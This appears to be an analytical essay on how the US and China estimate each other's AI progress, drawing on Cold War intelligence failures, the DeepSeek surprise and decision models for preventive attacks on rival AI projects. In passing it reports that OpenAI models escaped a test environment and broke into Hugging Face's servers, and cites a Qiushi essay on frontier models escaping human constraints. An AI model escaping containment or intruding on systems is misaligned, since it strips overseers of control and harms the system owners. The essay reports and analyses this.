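A count of chips inside China misses the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. They can lawfully use foreign data centers to access some advanced chips that they could not import. In March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each and trained a model on about 300 rented servers. Mahmood's comparison with Google would also miss those servers, because it covers only the chips that Chinese organisations own. But renting creates evidence outside Beijing's control. The owner of the servers has contracts, payment records and usage data, and American officials can put pressure on the owner or its government.

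These figures leave little doubt that China has much less AI compute than the United States. They probably don't establish China's total to within a factor of two, and they are even less useful for estimating how much of it any one developer could gather for a single project. More efficient designs, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, can also improve a model without extra compute.

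## How governments estimate a rival's progress, and their record

Chip counts, leaked plans and test scores help American or Chinese leaders only after analysts have turned them into an estimate and the leaders have decided to believe it. Governments with excellent sources have failed at both steps. The early Cold War provides the best evidence, because historians can now compare what Washington and Moscow believed about each other's weapons with what each side had.

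### How evidence becomes an estimate

Analysts interpret new evidence in the light of what they already believe. Suppose that two analysts in Beijing read the same stolen memo, in which an American executive predicts that AI will take over the company's research within a year. Both think the executive would be four times as likely to write this if the prediction were right as if it were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief,

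*odds after reading the memo* = *odds before* × 4.

The first analyst had given the prediction a 50 percent chance and, after reading the memo, gives it 80 percent. The second, who doubts that today's kind of AI can ever do research by itself, had given it 5 percent and now gives it only 17 percent. The two agree on how strongly the memo supports the prediction, but they would give their leaders opposite advice.

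Some questions are also harder to answer by spying than others. In *China's Thickening Information Fog*, Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon, distinguishes secrets from mysteries. Spies or sensors may uncover secrets, such as war plans and weapons systems. Mysteries, such as what a rival's leaders intend, have no concrete answer to steal, and analysts usually base their assessments of them on open material. The size of a Chinese computing cluster is a secret, but whether Beijing would use it to race for superintelligence is a mystery that Chinese leaders may not have settled themselves.

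### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The early atomic race is the closest precedent for a rivalry in which one side sees much more than the other. Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviets closely copied it in their first device. Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, supplied information separately, so Moscow could check one account against the other.

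In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Joseph Stalin that research on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and other foreign journals. He inferred from this that other countries were working on a bomb.

Stalin at first made little use of his spies' reports on the Western atomic bomb programme. His secret-police chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected that the stolen documents might be disinformation, and Soviet scientists spent time checking them. Stalin gave the bomb top priority only in August 1945, after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima and almost four years after his spies had begun reporting.

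American intelligence had no comparable source in the Soviet Union. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written in mid-1948, admitted that it could not determine how far the project had got. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. It also reported that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That may well have been true, but it was poor evidence that the bomb would come late, because an alarmed dictator can assign more people and money to a project.

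The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date in the forecast and almost four years before the most probable one.

The forecasters had estimated how quickly the Soviets could build a bomb largely by themselves. They consulted geologists because they expected a shortage of uranium to slow the project. According to *JOE-1* (2009), a collection of declassified records, American analysts still did not know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, or appreciate how much captured German scientists were contributing. A government that does not know what its rival has stolen will tend to underestimate the rival's speed. American forecasts of Chinese AI could go wrong in the same way if Beijing has stolen model weights or training methods without Washington finding out.

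Poor organisation made the forecast harder to correct. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes an analytical office at the CIA that had cut itself off from almost the entire defence and foreign policy establishment. The National Security Archive found in declassified papers that the office's staff had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they repeated the forecast of mid-1953 three days before President Harry Truman announced the Soviet test. When they repeated it, the test was already three weeks old, and other American officials had been studying the evidence for more than two weeks.

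### How the United States detected the test

The Air Force had a working detection system in 1949, although the official forecast did not expect a Soviet atomic test for another year. Its weather planes carried paper filters that trapped radioactive dust. The Soviets kept the test under tight security, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, but they could not stop debris from drifting over the Pacific. A plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected the first samples on 3 September. Six days later, in a memo that Foreign Policy later published, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told Truman about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

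Chemists then had to show that the dust came from a bomb. Nuclear fission produces many radioactive isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. If isotopes *A* and *B* decay at rates *λ_A* and *λ_B*, the ratio between them after time *t* is

*N_A* / *N_B* = *R*₀ × *e*^(−(*λ_A* − *λ_B*)*t*),

where *R*₀ is the ratio at the moment of fission. The chemists measured the ratio and solved for *t*. If several pairs of isotopes gave the same age, they had all formed at once in an explosion. A reactor would have produced them over weeks or months. The scientists dated the explosion to between 26 and 29 August.

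Some officials still doubted that the American atomic monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute at West Point quotes an account of "high-level doubters" who did not want to believe it and needed further intelligence before they accepted it. Truman's statement of 23 September 1949, *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, announced an explosion but did not say that the Soviets had a usable bomb. In January 1953, after three Soviet atomic tests, Truman told a reporter that he was still not convinced they had one.

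The announcement surprised Moscow too. Soviet intelligence had obtained the design of the American bomb, but according to the History News Network, the Soviets had no idea that the United States could detect and identify a distant nuclear test. They had hoped to keep their bomb secret so that Washington would have no reason to speed up its own nuclear work. Instead, the discovery contributed to NSC 68, an April 1950 report in which American officials called for a huge military build-up.

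The Modern War Institute's writers doubt that anything will detect superintelligence the way the paper filters detected the Soviet bomb. Satellites can photograph the data center where a company trains a model, but a successful training run leaves no debris outside the building, and observers may argue for months about whether the result counts as superintelligence. Air sampling also detected the Soviet bomb only after it had worked, which would have been too late for a government that wanted to prevent it.

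### The missile gap

A few years later, American intelligence made the opposite mistake. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. In August 1958 American analysts judged that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles deployed by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

The analysts mainly estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but politicians treated the figures as a forecast of how many they would produce. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while Army and Navy intelligence gave lower ones. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused the government of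 letting the United States fall behind.

American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and found no large missile force. But they photographed only part of the country, so analysts who believed the missiles existed could assume they were somewhere the planes had not yet flown. In June 1961 the majority estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. Photographs from the new Corona satellites then covered most of the areas where the Soviets might have put missiles. In September U.S. intelligence agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the Soviets had only about four operational launchers.

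The missile gap shows how a closed rival can appear stronger than it is. If analysts can see only a tenth of the places where a project might be, finding nothing there should barely change their minds. Better coverage corrected the missile estimate because finding no missiles became stronger evidence that they didn't exist. Anyone who already fears a secret Chinese AI project can likewise attribute a lack of evidence to Chinese secrecy. Satellites can provide much of the same coverage for large data centers.

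Secrecy led Washington to underestimate Soviet progress in 1949 and to exaggerate it a decade later. The shock of the first mistake, and then of Sputnik, made the second more likely because officials did not want to be responsible for missing another Soviet breakthrough.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Yet the preview of R1 and the report on V3, the model R1 was built on, had already been public for weeks.

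Other clues were older. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* describes Chinese press profiles from 2023, the year DeepSeek was founded, that mentioned the company's pursuit of AGI and even the size of its office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times. In November 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk translated a long interview with DeepSeek's founder into English. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used the company's chatbot by that autumn.

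Even so, senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said that R1 had surprised them. The Cipher Brief article infers that the intelligence agencies had not done enough to warn policymakers about what DeepSeek had achieved. Outsiders can't check this because the agencies' reports are secret, and the agencies may have written a warning that senior officials didn't read.

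The same critic argues that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following Chinese industrial policy. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year to help pay for compute. But the subsidy is a clue mainly in hindsight, because Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba and many start-ups, and an analyst who raised the alarm about every ambitious AI company there would usually have been wrong. The V3 report was much better evidence. Anyone who understood it in late December would have had more than three weeks to warn the White House before R1 appeared.

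The people best able to understand China's AI progress worked at American AI companies. American intelligence analysts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting them, according to the Cipher Brief article, because the agencies treated such conversations as foreign intelligence collection. The agencies had also devoted most of their resources to traditional threats such as foreign armies, and comparatively few to commercial technology.

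Many observers then overreacted. DeepSeek had reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The company said this excluded earlier research and failed experiments. Commentators nevertheless repeated the figure as the cost of catching up with OpenAI, and some concluded that compute no longer mattered much. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent more than $1 billion on servers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought V3 cost roughly what the steady fall in training costs would have led people to expect.

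### What American agencies conclude about Chinese AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. In March 2026, the annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence named China as the most capable competitor in AI. It also included a dedicated section on technology for the first time, according to Kozlowskyj (2026) in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*.

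US intelligence agencies believe that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) quotes them as saying that China is "driving AI adoption at scale", helped by its large talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. This is consistent with Kyle Chan's testimony about Beijing's priorities.

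The public judgement about Chinese AI capability is much less precise than the judgements about weapons. In Gabbard (2026), *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, the intelligence chief told senators that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. On Chinese AI, she gave only the ranking. She did not estimate the gap, China's compute or the chance of a sudden advance, and she did not mention superintelligence. Secret versions of the assessment may cover all of this, but Congress and the public have no official estimate that they can later compare with what happened, as historians did with the 1948 forecasts.

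Private specialists estimate that open Chinese models trail by three to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. In the same article, the security specialist Carlos Perez warns that Chinese models unavailable to the public could make the true gap smaller or larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more confident in May 2026, when he said the United States and China could have wholesome discussions about AI "because we are in the lead".

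Victor reports that CIA director William Burns had more than doubled the agency's budget for work on China by 2024. Meanwhile, the open material that analysts rely on was shrinking. Besides the restrictions on Chinese databases, Chinese ministries published 68 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2022, down from 88 percent in 2015. Beijing withheld its new five-year plan for science and innovation altogether. The New York Times had 12 correspondents in China in 2008 and two in 2024. About 15,000 American students a year went to China in the early 2010s, but 700 went in 2023, so American intelligence agencies will have fewer people with experience of the country to recruit.

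These losses mostly hurt the study of mysteries such as Beijing's intentions. Chinese companies' published models give American analysts far more technical evidence than they had about Soviet physics, and that evidence has kept growing. Victor also notes that some good reporting has survived. The Wall Street Journal, with a reduced staff, predicted China's 2022 leadership appointments more accurately than any other major outlet.

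RAND apparently thinks the government needs to do more. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, a RAND strategy for superintelligence includes developing tools to understand frontier AI, and the compute behind it, at home and abroad.

### China's system for following foreign technology

China has collected foreign science and technology from open sources on a large scale since the 1950s. Its central organisation for this work, now called the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, dates from 1956. Ministries, provinces and the armed forces run similar institutes. Their staff gather papers, patents, standards and company reports, translate them, and write digests for officials and engineers. In a 1991 textbook for defence analysts, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao estimated that open material could meet about 80 percent of the analysts' needs.

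William Hannas, a former CIA officer, and two colleagues described the system in their 2013 book *Chinese Industrial Espionage*. It already employed tens of thousands of people in the 1980s, and later American estimates run to about 100,000. Those totals include librarians and translators and cover every field of science, so they don't show how many people follow American AI. The United States has nothing of similar size devoted to foreign science. Its main open-source unit, inside the CIA, also has to follow politics, wars and economies around the world. Universities, think tanks and newsletters do much of the public work on Chinese AI.

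China also has an advantage in language. Many more Chinese engineers read English than American engineers read Chinese, so news from American companies reaches China quickly. On 8 September 2026, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, the website of a Party newspaper carried a Chinese account of the story by Global Times, which *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes in English translation.

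Readers can still draw different conclusions from the same disclosure. In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, including a more capable one it had not released, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Zhong Yan, writing that week for the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, treated the incident mainly as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety. A military analyst might instead have asked how far ahead the unreleased model was.

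An essay that Zhou Li published in September through a Beijing reading club is closer to an estimate of the gap. Zhou concludes that China is closing it, citing a ranking in which Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models and a hacking test in which GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5. But his survey of the model race leaves out the harder test of building working attacks, on which GLM-5.3 was well behind by Z.ai's own figures. It also compares only models that companies have announced, not internal ones.

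Zhou's essay shows how an observer with plenty of public information can select the parts that support a welcome conclusion. China's intelligence services may give the leadership far better-informed assessments, which can't be inferred from the essay.

### What Beijing may conclude about superintelligence

Even accurate reports about American AI would alarm Beijing only if its advisers believed that this kind of AI could lead to superintelligence. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that language models will lead to it. China could therefore concentrate on other designs and, if the doubters are wrong, be "blindsided" by an American breakthrough despite years of spy reports on the work behind it.

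Hannas and other researchers at Georgetown University collected examples of this scepticism in a 2025 study of Chinese critiques of language models. Zhu Songchun, a prominent critic, left a professorship in Los Angeles in 2020 and now runs a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. He compares language models to parrots, which repeat what they have heard, and wants AI to resemble crows, which can solve new problems from very little experience. Such critics often run research programmes that compete with language models for funding. But they also advise the government, so their doubts may influence how officials interpret American progress.

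Many Western scientists have the same doubts. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a report published in March 2025, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The largest American companies have nevertheless bet on scaling, and American officials hear from them often.

Leading Chinese developers are also moving away from the sceptics. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match human abilities but not yet to far exceed them. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who in September 2025 described superintelligence as the ultimate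 goal and AGI as only a step towards it.

Chinese officials have mostly discussed other dangers. Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, whose ministry would handle much of the spying on American laboratories, wrote about AI in *Qiushi* in April 2026. According to Trivium China (2026), he emphasised its use for choosing targets and supporting decisions in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. In September China dismissed American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) argued that Beijing was more worried that people would use AI to cause social disorder. Yet ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a July speech in which Xi Jinping told a conference that AI must always remain under human control.

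*Qiushi* went further on 16 November. In an essay on global AI governance, Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

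The passage is more informative than a similar article in an American magazine would be because, as Victor points out, what Chinese censors allow tends to reflect the Party's preferences. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors evidently did not regret publishing it. But jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers also understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the needs of developing countries. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind.

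The danger Qing Yuan describes also differs from the one at the centre of MAIM. He worries that AI could escape everyone's control, and he wants governments to manage that risk together. He criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, but he does not suggest that the United States could use superintelligence to overpower China. A government might worry about losing control of AI and give little thought to a rival using it to dominate. The essay is therefore good evidence that ideas about an intelligence explosion have reached the Party's theorists, but weak evidence that Xi expects an American bid for dominance.

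Chinese leaders may also receive distorted reports if subordinates try to confirm their leaders' existing fears. KGB officers did this in the early 1980s, when their leaders suspected that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The leaders ordered officers abroad to watch for signs, including lights left on late in government buildings. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, officers in London thought the theory was absurd but sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Britain was an open society where Soviet officers could read the newspapers and walk past the ministries, but this access did not correct the mistake because their superiors had already decided what the evidence meant.

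There is no public evidence that Chinese services are reporting on American AI in this way. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. This personal judgement assumes that Chinese leaders will understand AI much better in the coming years. Delaney's main reservation is that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development, so even very good spies might not be able to tell Beijing whether an American breakthrough threatened China's survival.

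## How unequal knowledge changes the incentive to strike first

Knowing little about a rival's AI can make a government more or less likely to attack. If it distrusts its own intelligence reports, it may hold back for fear of destroying a harmless project, or it may strike early because it cannot count on a clearer warning later. Its choice depends mainly on how the harm an attack would cause compares with the danger of letting the rival win.

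### A rule for deciding when to attack

Suppose that a government has a single chance to attack a rival's AI project. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the government knows, that the rival is close to dominance, and *q* the chance that an attack would stop the project. *D* is the loss that the government would avoid by stopping a real bid for dominance. (In the earlier timing condition, *D* stood for detection time.) *K* is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack is worthwhile if

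*p* × *q* × *D* > *K*.

Dividing both sides by *q* × *D* gives the probability above which an attack makes sense:

*p* > *K* / (*q* × *D*).

If the rival's dominance would be ten times as bad for the government as carrying out an attack, and attacks work half the time, the government should attack once it thinks the rival is more than 20 percent likely to be making a real bid for dominance.

Good intelligence affects both *p* and *q*. An agent who can tell Beijing how far an American project has progressed can often also identify which network or power line to attack.

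### An illustrative example

The numbers below only illustrate the rule, and nobody has measured them for either country. Each government starts by assuming a 10 percent chance that its rival is near dominance. Its intelligence services then either raise an alarm or report nothing.

| | Well-informed side | Poorly informed side |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats that set off an alarm | 90% | 60% |
| Harmless projects that set off an alarm | 5% | 30% |
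| Chance that an attack works (*q*) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of a real threat after an alarm | 67% | 18% |
| Probability of a real threat after silence | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Alarms that are false | 33% | 82% |

The probabilities can be worked out by counting alarms in 1,000 such situations, of which 100 are real threats. The well-informed side detects 90 of the threats and raises 45 false alarms, so 90 of its 135 alarms are real. The poorly informed side detects 60 and raises 270 false alarms, so only 60 of its 330 alarms are real. It also misses 40 real threats, compared with ten for the well-informed side, so its leaders have less reason to feel safe when there is no alarm.

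Whether either side attacks depends on the ratio of cost to loss, *K*/*D*.

| *K*/*D* | Well-informed side | Poorly informed side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Needs 20%; attacks after an alarm | Needs 40%; never attacks |
| 0.045 | Needs 7.5%; attacks after an alarm | Needs 15%; attacks after an alarm |
| 0.015 | Needs 2.5%; attacks after an alarm | Needs 5%; attacks even after silence |

A poorly informed government holds back when an attack would bring heavy losses, because its alarms are too unreliable to justify them. At the middle ratio of stakes to losses, it attacks after every alarm, and 270 of its 330 targets are harmless. When the stakes are far larger than the losses, a 6 percent chance that it has missed a threat is enough to make it attack even without an alarm. It then attacks all 1,000 times, and 900 of the targets are harmless. The well-informed government makes 45 mistaken attacks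 at each of the three ratios.

The poorly informed side also changes its behaviour more abruptly. It never attacks when *K*/*D* is above about 0.055 and always attacks when the ratio is below about 0.018, so a threefold change in how its leaders see the stakes takes it from one to the other. The well-informed side follows its intelligence at every ratio from 0.4 down to 0.007, a nearly sixtyfold range. A poorly informed government's behaviour therefore depends much more on how frightened its leaders are than on what its spies report.

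The starting belief also matters. If both governments initially thought a bid for dominance was only 1 percent likely, the poorly informed side would not attack at any of the three ratios. If they thought it was 30 percent likely, that side would attack without an alarm even at the middle ratio.

A real government can also wait, an option the rule leaves out. Waiting is safer for a government that expects to notice if the project comes close to success. A government that misses 40 percent of real threats has less reason to expect a second warning, so it may strike earlier than it would under the rule.

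### How a rival responds to the watcher's intelligence

The rule also treats the rival's plans as fixed, but a rival that knows its enemy's spies are poor will take more risks, and the enemy will expect this. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analyse a game in which a weak state secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. A strong state receives an intelligence report that is correct with probability *α*, then decides whether to attack. The weak state can prove it has no bomb by opening its facilities to inspectors, but some rulers would rather be attacked than do this.

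The weak state's payoff is 1 if it builds a bomb and keeps it, and 0 if the strong state destroys it. Not building is worth *w* if the strong state leaves it alone, and a smaller amount, *r*, if the strong state attacks anyway. Suppose that the strong state simply trusts its intelligence and attacks whenever the report says there is a bomb. Building then gives the weak state 1 − *α* on average, while not building gives *αw* + (1 − *α*)*r*. Building is the better choice if

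*α* < (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* + *w*).

In one example, *w* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.1, so the threshold is about 86 percent. Intelligence that is right 80 percent of the time is not good enough, because the weak state would build even if it knew every alarm would bring an attack. To make building less tempting, the strong state must also attack in some of the cases where its intelligence reports no bomb (37.5 percent of them in this example). A ruler who has no bomb but refuses inspection therefore risks attack even when the enemy's intelligence is correct. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that this was arguably Saddam Hussein's situation in 2003, when he did not have the weapons American leaders feared but did not cooperate fully with the inspectors.

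Above the threshold, the strong state never attacks after a report of no bomb. It sometimes holds back even after a report of a bomb, because it knows the weak state had little reason to build one and suspects the report is wrong. The weak state benefits too, since it faces fewer attacks, and it could even gain by leaking information to the strong state.

However, a small improvement in poor intelligence may not help. In the example, a ruler who refuses inspection builds the bomb about 53 percent of the time when the strong state's intelligence is no better than a coin toss, and 82 percent of the time when it is 80 percent accurate. As accuracy improves, the strong state attacks less often after a report of no bomb, and the ruler takes advantage of this. The probability of building falls to 16 percent or less only when accuracy passes the threshold.

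If the American and Chinese governments behaved like the states in this model, disclosures and leaks from American AI companies would make a mistaken Chinese attack less likely, and Chinese secrecy would make a mistaken American attack more likely. But the model assumes that the strong state would rather attack an innocent rival than leave a guilty one with a bomb. That assumption is reasonable for an air strike on a country that cannot hit back very hard, but much less reasonable when the target has nuclear weapons.

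Hiding can also backfire in a later version of the game. *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) lets the weak state jam its enemy's intelligence, with some chance of making the report worthless. Better jamming makes the strong state more willing to attack and leaves the weak state worse off if it refuses inspection. The weak state would benefit from giving up jamming if it could credibly promise to do so.

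This version also supports the pattern in the illustrative example. A strong state with very poor intelligence ignores its reports and acts on its prior belief. It attacks if it thinks the rival is likely to be building a bomb, and never attacks if it thinks that unlikely.

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) reach a similar conclusion about military build-ups that would quickly shift the balance of power. If a rival can see such a build-up, its threat of war will deter the state from starting. If the state can hide the build-up, it may hope to finish before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a build-up is under way.

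Much of the investment in AI is commercial, which complicates deterrence. In Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, visibility keeps the peace because a government that expects war can decide not to invest. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in compute commitments depend on what it expects customers to pay and what its competitors are building. Even if Beijing could see every chip, its threats might have little effect unless Washington was willing to restrain the companies.

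### How leaders compare the stakes with the cost

Most of the disagreement about whether AI could start a war concerns *D* and *K* rather than the quality of intelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider how AGI could alter the balance of power and when leaders might want to use force to stop it. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

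Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the later version's list of what leaders would consider: the size and speed of the shift in power, the effectiveness and cost of an attack, and whether conflict with the rival was inevitable. The size of the shift corresponds to *D*, the effectiveness of an attack to *q*, and its cost to *K*. If leaders think conflict is inevitable, *K* falls because attacking now costs them less compared with waiting.

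RAND finds the danger of a first strike greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the winner's lead will last. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, worries that advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the world may prepare them for it but also give them a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of an American race to build it believe, a rival that puts its own survival first has a strong motive to stop the United States from getting it.

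James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks such fears overstate what AI could do to a country with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces in one strike. An attacker could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, and the defender could move its missile launchers at random, use decoys and keep its communications off any network. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, since the enemy could add missiles or smuggle in a bomb. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race would keep its most important protection, and *D* would be much smaller than supporters of MAIM suppose.

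The risk of nuclear war also limits how low *K*/*D* can go. If a government thinks a nuclear war would be as bad as living under a rival's superintelligence, *K*/*D* cannot be smaller than the chance that its attack would start one. For the ratio to fall to 0.015, at which the poorly informed side attacks without an alarm, that side's leaders would have to put this chance below 1.5 percent. They might believe this of a cyberattack that slowed down a training run, but they are unlikely to believe it of a missile strike on the other country's mainland.

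Because leaders act on what they believe about AI, a government could still attack to stop a weapon that was never possible. In the same volume, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the AI race to the Japanese government of 1941, which chose a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse. But Mueller notes that leaders generally dislike knowingly taking large risks, and that major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because the harm they would cause is obvious.

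Covert attacks are more tempting than open ones because an attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller points out that a low chance of success discourages a rival only if it loses something by trying, and some ways of attacking AI need very little money or manpower. For a covert attack of this kind, *K* may be low enough that a government would act on evidence it would never use to justify a war. Mueller adds that the attacks that are easiest to conceal may also do less damage, which lowers *q* or shortens the delay. A limited attack can still lead to a larger one if the victim discovers who was responsible.

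In another chapter of the volume, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University treats uncertainty as the main danger. She thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster but more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees about speed, arguing that competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it must strike first. In the illustrative example, greater transparency reduces mistaken attacks, but faster progress leaves less time to confirm an alarm, so Kreps's proposal helps only if transparency improves more than the deadlines shrink.

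### Whether China would attack the American lead

China may be the better-informed side. Beijing can read about the pace of AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and its agents may know much that the companies have not published. These sources could also help it choose targets. China is also behind in AI, so it would have more to fear from an American breakthrough than Washington would from the present state of Chinese AI.

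Delaney breaks the case for a successful Chinese threat into three claims. Each probability assumes that the claims before it are true:

- China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

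Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 percent. The original estimates also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war.

Delaney's estimate is consistent with RAND's view that war is unlikely, because the attacks Delaney considers most likely would fall short of war. The mildest on Delaney's list are cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, followed by sabotage that China could deny, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Delaney considers the more severe attacks, which include assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear attacks, much less likely.

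The main reason to expect an attack is that China could not trust American promises about how superintelligence would be used. Washington might pledge not to use it to overthrow the Chinese government, but once the United States had overwhelming power, nobody could enforce the pledge. Delaney considers a technical version of this pledge, in which American developers train their models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor model that lacks the same rule. Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit on its own actions.

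Several things might stop China from attacking American AI projects. It would fear retaliation, and no two nuclear powers have yet fought a major direct war. Physical attacks on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside what governments now consider normal, though Delaney notes that views about strategy can change quickly. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centers would seem less extraordinary.

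China also has no obvious moment to act. The United States could enlarge its training runs and automate its research gradually, so that no single step looked worth a war. For example, OpenAI's published figures show that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed doubled between March and October 2026. Beijing could follow that increase closely and still not know which percentage should count as a red line.

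Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a useful line can be drawn at an intelligence recursion, which does not include research in which AI only assists people. By that definition OpenAI had not crossed the line in 2026, since people still set its research priorities. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals do not seem eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney agrees that ambiguity can deter, and adds that China could show where its limits are by starting with mild attacks.

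A vague threat may persuade a cautious rival to stay well away from the line, but it doesn't help the government making the threat judge whether a particular project has crossed it. An attack that knocks out a power grid is obvious to everyone, whereas outsiders may disagree about how much of a company's research its AI is doing.

### Copying instead of attacking

China could also respond to the American lead by stealing an advanced American model. Wildeford and Delaney think it could very likely do this, and so stay competitive without sabotage. Theft is usually less dangerous than an attack because both countries already spy on each other and neither treats spying as an act of war. Theft would also give China a model, whereas sabotage would only delay the United States.

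Mueller describes a scenario in which China is content to let the United States build AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology. Beijing would then prioritize espionage, and an attack would damage research it hoped to acquire. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

In the decision rule, the option of copying reduces *D*, because an American breakthrough is less frightening if China expects to have the same model a few weeks later. Good access to American secrets increases China's incentive to attack by giving Beijing earlier warning and making an attack more likely to succeed, but it also reduces that incentive by making an attack less necessary.

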